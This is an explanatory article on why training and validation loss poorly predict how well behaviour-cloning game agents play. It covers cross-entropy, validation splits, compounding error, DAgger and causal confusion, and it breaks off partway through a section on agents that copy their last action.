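# Why training and validation loss are poor guides to how well behaviour-cloning agents play

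## What does a behaviour-cloning agent learn, and what do its losses measure?

Behaviour cloning teaches a computer to do a task from recordings of a person doing it. A neural network learns to predict the person's next action from what the person could see at each moment. ALVINN, a network that steered a road vehicle, used the method in 1989, and researchers now apply it to robots, cars and video games. For video games, it requires only the game, a recording tool and some players, according to *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020).

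To build an agent for the 1996 shooter Quake, Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, started from 6,849 recordings of people playing, about 475 hours in all. Each recording is a demonstration, a sequence of observations (here screen images) and the actions that went with them (here keys, mouse buttons and mouse movement). The network fitted to these demonstrations is a policy, a function from observations to actions or to probabilities over actions. Ten times a second, it takes in the last four screen images, which span 300 milliseconds. It outputs a probability that each of 33 keys and three mouse buttons is down, and two numbers for horizontal and vertical mouse movement. It has no map, no health reading and no memory beyond those four images.

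In each iteration of training, the program takes a batch of moments from the recordings, compares the policy's predictions with what the players did, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Each run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and runs that differ only in seed produce different policies. Malyshau's run took 32,320 iterations, and the checkpoint used for play came from iteration 30,000.

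These counts are less informative than they look. Malyshau calls the run one "sampled epoch" because it passed once through 517,048 selected four-image windows, 3.27% of those available. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained on recordings of 20 games for only 12,400 iterations. They still covered about three quarters of a full epoch because they used batches of 128, compared with at most 16 in Malyshau's run.

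The finished policy can be scored offline or in closed loop. Offline scoring compares the policy's predictions with the human player's actions in fixed recordings, so the next image is always whatever the player saw next. In closed-loop scoring, the policy plays the game and its own actions affect the next image. Each closed-loop run is called a rollout, and in-game competence means success in rollouts, such as score, progress or levels finished. In a first batch of 20 rollouts, each 120 seconds of game time, Malyshau's policy got through the opening areas of Quake's first level every time but never finished the level. Its training only improved its predictions of recorded key presses and mouse movements, and included no reference to doors, health or exits.

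### The loss on four frames

Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, write the general form of the objective: choose the weights that minimise the summed distance between the demonstrated actions and the policy's predictions. For keys and other discrete choices the usual distance is cross-entropy. Averaged over N frames it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | o)

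where o is the observation in a frame, a is the action the player took there, and π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave to that action. Only the probability of the player's actual choice enters. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost climbs without limit as the probability goes to zero.

Take an invented game with three actions (forward, left, fire), four frames of play, and two policies, A and B.

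| Frame | Player's action | A's probability for it | Cost (−ln) | B's probability for it | Cost (−ln) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| 2 | forward | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| 3 | left | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.45 | 0.799 |
| 4 | fire | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Mean | | | 0.785 | | 0.684 |

Policy B has the lower loss, but A can still have the higher top-1 accuracy, which is the fraction of frames in which a policy's most likely action matches the player's. If B assigned a probability of 0.50 to "forward" in frames 3 and 4, its most likely action would match the player's in two of the four frames, while A's matches in three. Nearly three quarters of A's total loss comes from the single frame in which the player fired. The formula weights every frame equally, so the loss is the same whether that shot decided a fight or wasted a bullet.

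Perplexity gives the same information as L on another scale. It is e raised to the power L, or 2.19 for A and 1.98 for B. A policy that guesses evenly among K actions has perplexity K, and a policy that is always certain and right has perplexity 1. In *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025), a model for many 3D games reached a validation perplexity of 1.40 when it learned from a tenth of the labelled recordings, and 1.08 when it also learned from public videos with inferred actions. These perplexities correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.93 on the player's actual input. A probability of 0.93 doesn't imply near-mastery of the games, because players hold keys down for many frames at a time and a large share of those inputs are easy to guess.

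In real data, too, agents with the same loss can differ in accuracy. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports a cross-entropy of 0.54 for two agents that play the cooperative card game Hanabi, but a two-player agent had 63% accuracy and a cloned three-player agent had 51%. Accuracy also has the weakness that it depends on which moments are counted. Shan and colleagues scored a published model's keyboard predictions in slices of 50 milliseconds. Its accuracy was 16.11% over slices in which the player or the model did something, and 69.78% when slices in which neither did anything were also included and counted as correct.

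A loss of zero is usually out of reach. If half the players turn left at a fork and half turn right, and nothing on screen indicates which way a player will go, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for each, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to the test loss of their largest model as its training data grew, and estimated a floor of 1.111 in keyboard perplexity. That figure is an extrapolation for one kind of model, but it means that a loss can stop falling because the images contain no further information that would improve the predictions.

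The loss also scores probabilities, but the game needs actions, and the rule for turning probabilities into actions changes how the agent plays without changing its loss. In frame 4, a policy that always takes its most likely action never chooses B, while one that samples from its probabilities chooses B four times in ten and A once in ten. Pearce and Zhu used both rules in one Counter-Strike agent. Sampling made its movement jerky, so they took the most likely movement instead. But they sampled reloading, jumping and firing, because these rarely had a probability above 0.5 and the agent would hardly ever have done them otherwise.

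Many agents, including those of Malyshau and of Pearce and Zhu, also predict each key separately. Suppose half the players in some situation step left and reload while the other half stand still and fire. A policy that predicts each key separately can get every key's probability right and still step left while firing a quarter of the time, which none of the players did.

### Mouse movement and action error

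Mouse movement is a quantity, so the natural loss is a distance, and distances bring a problem of their own. Let a path split around a pillar, with half the players turning 30 degrees left and half turning 30 degrees right. A policy that predicts "30 degrees right" is perfect half the time and 60 degrees off otherwise, for a mean squared error of 1,800. A policy that predicts "straight on" is always 30 degrees off and scores 900. The lower loss belongs to the policy that walks into the pillar. (Mean absolute error cannot separate them: both score 30.)

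Pearce and Zhu ran into this problem in early experiments, where their agent steered midway between two pathways. To avoid it, they divided mouse movement into 19 horizontal and 13 vertical options, finer near zero where aiming needs precision, and trained with cross-entropy as if each option were a key. However, cross-entropy doesn't distinguish near misses from large errors. It depends only on the probability the agent assigns to the exact option the player used, regardless of whether the rest goes to a slightly smaller turn or to a turn in the opposite direction.

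Other agents keep the movement continuous and learn to generate it. The agent in *TaskFrame* (2026) predicts keys as classes, but uses flow matching to predict camera motion as changes of yaw and pitch in degrees. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated action with random noise, and the network learns the direction that leads back to the clean action. During play, the network starts from pure noise and follows the directions it predicts to reach an action. The training loss is the error in the directions predicted during training, averaged over all noise levels, not the error in the final action.

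For that there is a separate measure, action error. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, needed one to compare four kinds of robot policy whose losses were not on a common scale, since only one of the four losses was itself an error in the actions. Cowling ran each policy as it would run on the robot and took the mean absolute difference from the demonstration:

MAE = (1 / NHJ) Σ |â − a|

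Here â is the action the policy outputs and a is the demonstrated action. The sum runs over N frames, H time steps ahead and J joints of the arm. For a game camera, J would be 2 (yaw and pitch). Predictions get worse further into the future, so the same policy looks worse when scored over 100 steps than over 24. Action error and training loss don't always move together. In the robot simulations in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), the flow-matching loss on held-out data kept growing while the squared error of the generated actions levelled off.

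### Which recordings to hold back

All of these measures depend on the recordings they are computed on. Training loss is the average error on the recordings the policy learned from, and a large network can lower it by memorising them. Validation loss, which some works call held-out or test loss, is the same average on recordings kept out of training. How much more researchers can learn from it than from training loss depends on which recordings they held out.

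| Held out | What training and validation still share | What a low validation loss then indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | Episodes, players, levels | The policy can fill the gaps between moments it has seen |
| Whole episodes | Players, levels | It can predict fresh play on familiar ground |
| Players | Levels | It can predict people whose habits are new to it |
| Levels or games | Often the players | It can predict play in new surroundings |

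Splitting by frame is the weakest test, because consecutive video frames are almost identical. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes this mistake in gesture recognition, where shuffling all frames before dividing them puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. The problem would be worse with an agent like Malyshau's, because each input is a run of four images and neighbouring inputs can share three of them.

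*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measures the effect for a network that separates the colour of surfaces from the light falling on them. On the same video data, the quality of one of its outputs was 17.65 decibels (higher is better) when frames were split at random and 16.16 when whole scenes were held out. Training on the earlier part of each scene and testing on the later part gave 17.28, so splitting by time removed only a quarter of the advantage of random splitting. The size of the gap may differ in games, since this was an image analysis task, but consecutive game frames resemble one another for the same reason as consecutive video frames.

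Researchers who train game agents often hold out whole episodes. Malyshau held out 342 complete recordings. Shan and colleagues split theirs by recording session, kept overlapping windows on the same side of the split, and state that the split is within games, with no new games held out. Other studies hold out players. *PlayerEmbed* (2026), on recognising people from their inputs, reserves whole sessions of known players for one test and a separate set of 1,000 unknown players for another. In *Robo-Saber*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled people playing the virtual-reality game Beat Saber. They held out a tenth of the players and a tenth of the maps, so that every test paired a new person with a new map.

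*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a review of a widely used archive of 128 time-series datasets, argues that whether a train-test split is valid depends on the task. A system meant for new people should be tested on people who are not in its training data, while a system meant to recognise known people should be tested on new recordings of them. In 24 of the datasets, the split broke whichever of these rules applied. For a game agent, the right split similarly depends on where it will have to play.

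People rely on training and validation loss because measuring play directly is laborious. Cowling notes that a person has to watch each run of a real robot for several minutes and then reset the scene, whereas validation loss can be computed with the existing training code. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue and colleagues say that preparing even one game for automatic scoring takes a long time. They judged play mostly by eye and warned that offline numbers might not match actual play. Loss can be computed without running the game. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), for example, studies loss on 8.6 years of recorded play from the multiplayer game *Bleeding Edge*. Loss is also precise. Malyshau's held-out recordings contain 844,831 windows, which is a large sample even though the windows overlap heavily, whereas zero finishes in 20 rollouts leaves a 95% interval of 0 to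 16% for the true finish rate.

### Four kinds of unseen observation

A policy can face several kinds of unseen situation when it plays. The mildest is a frame that falls between two training frames from the same episode. Next is a new episode on a familiar level, such as another run through the same corridor where the player meets the monsters in a slightly different order. A new level or a new game changes the walls, the textures and perhaps the rules. The agent's own mistakes can also put it in unseen situations, such as standing with its face against a wall that no player would have walked into.

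Validation sets usually cover new moments and new episodes, and a researcher who has recordings of other levels can add those. The agent's own mistakes are harder to include, because recordings of competent people contain few of them and cannot contain some of them at all. The most common failure in Cowling's robot study was an arm that never left its rest pose. No held-out demonstration could include that, because the demonstrator always moved. In Quake, Malyshau's policy repeatedly got stuck looking at nearby walls or water. The human recordings contain frames that look similar, but the players in them can turn different ways.

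Researchers can record such situations on purpose. For their 2026 model, Yue and colleagues let a trained policy play while a person watched, took over when it got stuck and steered it back to a sensible position. From these recordings, they trained only on the person's actions, which made up less than 1% of their labelled data. A validation set could include recordings like these too, but they would show the mistakes of the policy that was playing at the time, and the next policy will make different ones.

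## Why can a small prediction error become a large failure in play?

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a simple example in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They had a person steer round a track in the game Super Tux Kart, then fitted a linear policy that maps the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, to a joystick position. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft textbook chapter that retells the case, the policy's error on held-out data was close to its training error, so overfitting was not the problem. The kart still fell off three or four times a lap. More laps of demonstration didn't help, because most laps were very similar.

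The person who recorded the demonstrations kept to the middle of the track. The policy's small steering errors took the kart towards the edge, where the images looked unlike most of the recordings and the policy's predictions were worse. This difference between the observations in the demonstrations and those the policy encounters when it acts is called covariate shift. Compounding error is the process in which one mistake leads to unfamiliar observations and so to further mistakes. Validation loss doesn't measure either effect, because it is computed offline on recorded observations, not on those that result from the policy's own actions.

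### How the cost can grow with the square of the time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose an episode lasts T decisions (T is called the horizon) and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step the kart spends off the track. Call whoever made the demonstrations the expert. Let ε be the policy's error rate, the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states of the game that the expert visits. Then

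J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost over the episode and J(π*) is the expert's.

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state:

1. Let e_t be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t of an episode the expert is playing. These probabilities average ε, so over the episode they add up to Tε.
2. Until the policy's first error, its episode is identical to one the expert could have played. The probability that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most e_t.
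3. After that error the policy may be in states the expert never visits, and ε puts no limit on what it does there. In the worst case, each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain (counting step t) costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert.

The extra cost is therefore at most Σ e_t (T − t + 1), which is at most T × Tε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps each mistake can affect. If the errors are spread evenly over the episode, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, or about half of T²ε.

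In some games, the expected penalty reaches the full T²ε. One example is a game that opens with a choice of two doors. Steps behind the right door carry no penalty, while each step behind the wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and there is no way back. A policy copies the expert perfectly except at the doors, where it chooses wrongly with probability Tε. Averaged over all T decisions, its error rate is only ε. But a wrong choice at the doors brings the full penalty of T, so the expected penalty is T²ε. With T = 1,200 and ε = 0.0001, the policy makes one wrong decision in 10,000 on average, yet loses 12% of its games at the first step.

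Errors can also do lasting damage without any trap in the game. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, the previous item is always correct. In use, the program has to rely on its own last prediction. With two possible items, a mistake makes the following predictions wrong too, until a second mistake happens to reverse it. The expected number of mistakes is

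T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For T = 1,200 and ε = 0.001, that is about 373 mistakes. The same program would make 1.2 mistakes in offline scoring, which corrects its input after every step.

### One minute of play

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy that controls a simulated car 20 times a second, so a one-minute drive takes 1,200 decisions. Malyshau's two-minute Quake rollouts, at ten decisions a second, also take 1,200. If each decision has an independent probability ε of error and any error is fatal, the probability of finishing a run is (1 − ε)^1200.

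| Error rate ε | Expected errors in 1,200 decisions | Chance of surviving | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 144 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1,440 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.000006 | 14,400 |

A policy that matches the expert on 99.9% of decisions would fail this test seven times in ten. To pass nine times in ten, it could make only about one error per 11,400 decisions.

The quadratic bounds of 1,440 and 14,400 in the last column are uninformative, because the total cost of a 1,200-step episode can't exceed 1,200. T²ε is below T only when ε is below 1/T, which is about 0.00083 here. At higher error rates, the theorem is compatible with anything from perfect play to total failure.

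### Mistakes that can be put right

Most mistakes in most games aren't fatal. Kieto's policy had a mean steering error of about 0.013 offline, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it deviated slightly from the expert almost all the time. Yet it drove for hours on an empty road without a collision. If every error had been fatal, it would have needed an error rate below one in 100,000 to have even a 50% chance of lasting an hour, or 72,000 decisions. The driving result is Kieto's own observation rather than a benchmark score, and the policy had help from the simulator, which supplied the positions of the lane ahead. But the result still shows that a policy can correct small steering errors on an empty road moments after making them.

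For this reason, *An Invitation to Imitation* recommends treating T as an effective horizon, meaning how long the effects of one mistake can last, rather than as the number of decisions in the episode. In the kart experiment, the game put a fallen kart back at the centre of the track, which limited the damage from each fall. In a game without such resets, one mistake can affect everything that follows.

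Ross and colleagues quantify this with a number u, the most that one wrong action by the policy can raise the total cost if the expert takes over for the rest of the episode. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, but in the game with two doors, u is T.

They prove that a policy's extra cost is at most uTε if ε is its error rate on the states it visits itself. The proof replaces the policy with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the episode. Suppose the policy plays the first t steps of one run and the expert plays the rest, while in a second run the expert takes over one step sooner. The runs differ only in who acts at step t, in a state the policy has reached itself. An error there adds at most u to the expected cost, so the expected costs of the two runs differ by at most u times the probability of an error. Adding up the T differences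 gives uTε. With u = 5, T = 1,200 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 6, whereas T²ε is 1,440.

Validation loss can't supply the ε in this bound, because it is measured on states the expert visited. A mistake the expert could easily recover from may still be permanent for the policy. Ross and colleagues found an example in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle instead of jumping over it. Any competent player could have recovered by jumping, so u was small for this mistake. But the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to one.

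### DAgger

When a policy reaches states the expert never showed it, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do in those states. The simplest version trains a separate policy for every step. The first policy learns from the expert's opening moves. The program runs that policy for one step, then hands control to the expert. The expert's actions at step two are used to train the second policy, and so on. Each policy learns from the kind of states it will face, but one minute of play would need 1,200 policies.

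DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, does the same job with a single policy:

1. Record the expert playing and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy play, and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states. The game does not carry out these answers; they serve only as labels.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.
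5. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert makes some of the moves in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that later policies will never reach.

On the kart track, each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it did not fall at all. Ross and Bagnell's earlier method, which randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., each round added 5,000 labelled states. More recordings of the expert did not improve play there, while DAgger's policies got stuck against obstacles in early rounds and learned from the labels how to get free. Both games used simple linear policies, so a larger network might have made fewer errors to begin with. In one card-game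 test, DAgger did not help.

DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy on all the states collected in the N rounds. The argument comes from online learning, the study of predictors that face a new loss in every round, which an adversary may have chosen. If a predictor is retrained on all past data, its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. DAgger measures the loss in each round on the states that the current policy has just produced, so if the average loss over the rounds is low, at least one policy must predict the expert well on its own states.

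The main change is therefore that DAgger's loss measures how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in the states the policy reaches, whereas behaviour cloning's loss measures this in the states the expert reaches. The factor u converts a low DAgger loss into a limit on cost.

The guarantee holds for strongly convex losses, which rules out ordinary neural networks, although *An Invitation to Imitation* reports that the method often works well without this condition. The guarantee is also weak when ε_N is large. The chapter describes a drone that learned with DAgger to fly between trees using only its current view. Sometimes it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More labels can't correct this error, because the drone has no memory of trees it can no longer see. DAgger also needs someone to provide the labels. In a shooter, a person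 would have to give the right mouse movement for a screen that doesn't respond to it. Yue and colleagues' recordings of a person taking over from a stuck agent avoid this difficulty, because the person is in control of the game.

### When covariate shift is harmless

Behaviour cloning often works despite these worst cases. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, tested it on seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations each and seven random seeds. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 5,349 on average against the expert's 5,496. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 4,605 against 4,487. The only sizeable gap was on the four-legged Ant (3,353 against 4,186), where scores varied widely for both behaviour cloning and the expert. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, likewise found that behaviour cloning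 solved every task in one set of control experiments, given 25 demonstrations and enough training.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes to explain when cloning is enough. They assume unlimited data, so the remaining errors come from what the policy can represent and which states the expert visited.

| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert's behaviour? | Does the expert visit the states the policy reaches? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
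|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Does not matter | None, since ε falls to zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε |

C is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the expert does. If players spend 0.1% of their time facing a wall and the policy spends 2%, the ratio for that state is 20, and errors there matter 20 times as much in play as in the validation loss. With C = 20, u = 3, T = 1,200 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 72. This bound grows in proportion to T, so moderate covariate shift multiplies the effect of errors without making them compound.

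In the Goldilocks regime, the expert's recordings contain the recoveries the policy needs, but too few to affect the average loss much. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then giving more weight to the recorded moments that resemble those states. This needs no further help from the expert, and a game can serve as its own simulator. In the hard regime, the recordings contain no such moments to reweight. Mario beside the obstacle is an example of the hard regime, because a linear policy couldn't reproduce the planner and the planner never stood in that spot.

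The standard control tasks fall into the easy regime partly because the expert is usually another neural network, trained by trial and error, that acts on the same readings the cloned policy receives. A policy with enough capacity can copy it almost exactly. A person playing Quake, by contrast, remembers the level, hears monsters behind doors and has a plan. None of this is in the four images Malyshau's policy receives, so some of its errors would remain however much data it had. It also tends to get stuck facing walls, which suggests that it spends far more time there than players do. Agents cloned from human play are therefore likely to be in the Goldilocks or hard regime, and good results on control benchmarks are weak evidence about them.

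Spencer and colleagues also describe a car that brakes because it braked a moment ago. Other researchers attribute this to causal confusion, in which an agent relies on features that correlate with the expert's action but do not cause it. Spencer and colleagues see the braking as an especially visible form of covariate shift.

### When log loss removes the horizon

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), studied how the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. They showed that behaviour cloning with log loss (the cross-entropy L) can need no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one if three conditions hold. The expert must be among the policies the network can represent. The same network must act at every step, so that every step helps train it. And the total reward of an episode must stay within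 a fixed range R however long the episode is, as when the only outcomes are winning and losing and R is 1.

The error over whole episodes has to be small. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe this error as the Hellinger distance between trajectories, which compares the probabilities of complete sequences of states and actions under the policy and under the expert. The distance is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training with log loss is one way to reduce it.

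Log loss can be used to bound how often a policy departs from the expert during an episode. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the policy samples its actions. The probability that the policy copies a whole episode of T decisions is the product of the probabilities it gives to the expert's actions. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this probability is at least e^(−TL) on average, where L is the mean log loss per decision. The chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point is therefore at most 1 − e^(−TL), which is no more than TL, and its average return is at most R × TL below the expert's. If L is 0.0001 and T is 1,200, a policy copying an expert that always wins loses at most about 11% of its games.

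TL includes the horizon T, but this dependence disappears when TL is written as a function of the data. With n complete demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the squared Hellinger distance between trajectories falls roughly as log|Π|/n. Longer episodes have more decisions to get right, but each demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from, and the two effects cancel. If every step can add 1 to the total cost, then R equals T, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than T² because the error per decision shrinks as episodes get longer. The older theorem is still true, but it describes a policy whose error rate stays fixed as the horizon grows.

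When the expert's choices vary, as human players' do, part of L is unavoidable, and only the excess above that minimum measures the agent's error. The guarantee also becomes weaker. If the excess is Δ per decision, the agent does worse than the expert by at most R√(TΔ/2), which is about 0.24R when Δ = 0.0001 and T = 1,200.

This result weakens the case for DAgger where its conditions hold, but the comparison depends on what is counted. *An Invitation to Imitation* and the early theorems count mistakes, while Foster and colleagues count demonstrations. *A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (2024) counts labelled states, again for a deterministic expert that the policy can represent. By that count, a version of DAgger that requests one label per round does better than behaviour cloning, which needs a label at every step of every demonstration. Swamy considers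 errors that persist because of limited data, imperfect training or missing information, and concludes that methods using only recordings face fundamental barriers to preventing compounding error, while interaction is enough to prevent it. The disagreement is mostly about whether the avoidable error can be driven close to zero. That seems doubtful when an agent imitates people playing complex games and sees only a few frames of video.

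### Why continuous actions are harder

All of these bounds use the probability that the policy takes exactly the expert's action. This makes sense for keys but not for mouse movement, where a predicted turn of 12.41 degrees counts as an error if the expert turned 12.40. Simchowitz and colleagues give a case in which a learner trained on n examples can get within an average distance of 1/n of the expert's action but never matches it exactly, so its error rate is 1 and all the bounds above are useless.

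Simchowitz and colleagues show that keeping the learner's actions close to the expert's isn't enough to prevent large failures, even in a setting that looks safe. The system they study is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert does. The expert is deterministic and responds smoothly to the state. The learner sees only recordings of the expert and doesn't know how the system responds to actions. It must produce a "simple" policy, one that responds smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, has the same distribution in every state.

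Under these conditions there are tasks in which a learner can make its error on the expert's states as small as some ε_n, which shrinks with the number of demonstrations n, and yet the cost in execution is at least

C × min(1.05^H × ε_n, 1/(ML²))

Here H is the horizon, C is a constant, and L and M limit how sharply the policy can respond to a change of state (this L is not the loss). The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The growth stops when the cost reaches the ceiling set by the second term.

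The proof sets up two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the recordings can't be used to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors there grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, a cloned policy trained on squared error drifted far from the expert's path. Sending no commands gave larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and this approach eventually did better than every learned policy.

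The theorem holds for any method that learns only from the recordings, but it has exceptions. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates its action from random noise, drifted less, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. The theorem covers neither kind of policy, because neither is simple in the sense it requires. Behaviour cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the system can be unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in some tasks.

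Pearce and Zhu divided mouse movement into bins, which turns it back into a discrete choice. But the rounding introduces a small error, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can compound too. They prove that there are tasks where a small prediction error becomes a large failure, but not that aiming in a shooter is one of them, and nobody can tell from the offline error alone whether it is.

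### From a measured loss to a claim about play

For discrete actions, the validation loss L limits the error rate on the validation data. L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Because 1 − p is never more than −ln p, a policy that samples its actions is expected to disagree with the expert on at most a fraction L of decisions. A policy that always takes its most likely action can be wrong only where p is 0.5 or less. Each such decision adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so this policy's error rate is at most L/0.69.

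If L is far enough below 1/T, this gives a guarantee. A loss of 0.00005 would mean that a sampling policy copies the expert without a single deviation in at least 94% of 1,200-decision episodes, as long as those episodes start and unfold like the ones in the validation set. Losses in game research are far higher. The validation perplexity of 1.08 that Yue and colleagues reached corresponds to a loss of about 0.077, which adds up to 92 over 1,200 predictions, and the guarantee needs a sum well under 1. Some of that loss comes from unavoidable variation between players, but we can't tell how much from a single loss figure.

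Above that range, the theorems don't show whether a policy will play well or badly, because their upper limit on how badly it can do is beyond the worst possible score. They also can't rank two policies. In the game with two doors, a policy with an error rate of 0.0001 can lose 12% of its games, while one with an error rate of 0.01 loses none if all its errors come when the choice makes no difference.

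Kieto calls low validation loss necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. It follows from the theorems that low loss is not sufficient, but it is not necessary either in games where good players do different things. If half of the players go left at a fork and half go right, a policy that picks each direction half the time plays as well as they do, even though its loss there is 0.69.

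To learn more from an offline error, a researcher needs to know how much harm a single mistake does (u) and how far the policy's states differ from the players' (C). The validation loss measures neither. Estimating C takes rollouts, because only they show which states the policy reaches. If an expert labels those states, the policy's error rate on them can serve as ε in the uTε bound, but this requires running the game.

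## How can an agent predict a player's actions for the wrong reasons?

When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, a dashboard light comes on. A network trained on video shot inside the car can predict the braking from either the pedestrian or the light. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two copies of such a network, one that sees the full picture and one with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the one with the dashboard covered drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after someone brakes.

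This is causal confusion, and its characteristic sign is that the agent plays worse when given more information. Held-out recordings don't reveal the problem because a person is driving in those too, so the light still comes on whenever the car brakes. The light stops being a reliable cue for braking only when the policy controls the brake.

Switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes could separate the two explanations. Recordings contain no such experiments, and statistics can't always replace them. de Haan and colleagues tried a statistical test on MountainCar, a small control task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley. They gave the policy the two readings that determine the expert's action, plus the expert's previous action. The two readings shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's next action, and the previous action shared 0.65.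 Once they accounted for the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, and the highest was for the previous action, which doesn't determine what the expert does next.

The researchers then created the problem deliberately in three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, by printing the previous action as a small number on the screen. They trained some policies on these screens and others on the normal screens, using the same network and demonstrations. All of them reached a validation error near zero. With more demonstrations, the policies trained without the number approached the expert's score, while those trained with it needed far more data or never got there. In Pong, the policy trained with the number had a lower validation loss but also a lower score than the one trained without it.

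Nobody has to print the number for this to happen. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V, where one policy received the car's recent positions and another did not. The first had the better validation score (0.834 against 0.989, lower being better) but needed 2.9 interventions on average against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely. (The paper labels the validation score perplexity, but perplexity as defined earlier can't be below 1, so it is probably some other measure of loss.)

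To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act under any guess about which inputs matter. They let it play under different guesses and kept the guess that scored best, which took tens of episodes in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The method also removed the handicap in Pong and UpNDown. Asking the expert to label situations, instead of using the score, did not work in the Atari games. They think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of reward.

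### Copying the last action

A policy that sees two or more consecutive images can often infer the last action from how the view changed. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car that waits at a red light and pulls away on green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every moment of that recording correctly except when the car pulls away, but on the road it would wait forever. The researchers expect such copying wherever successive actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the observations.

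Key presses in games fit this description. Suppose a player presses or releases a key once every 20 frames on average, with the same chance in every frame. A policy that gives a probability of 0.95 to "same as last frame" is right 95% of the time, and its loss is

−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20 nats per frame

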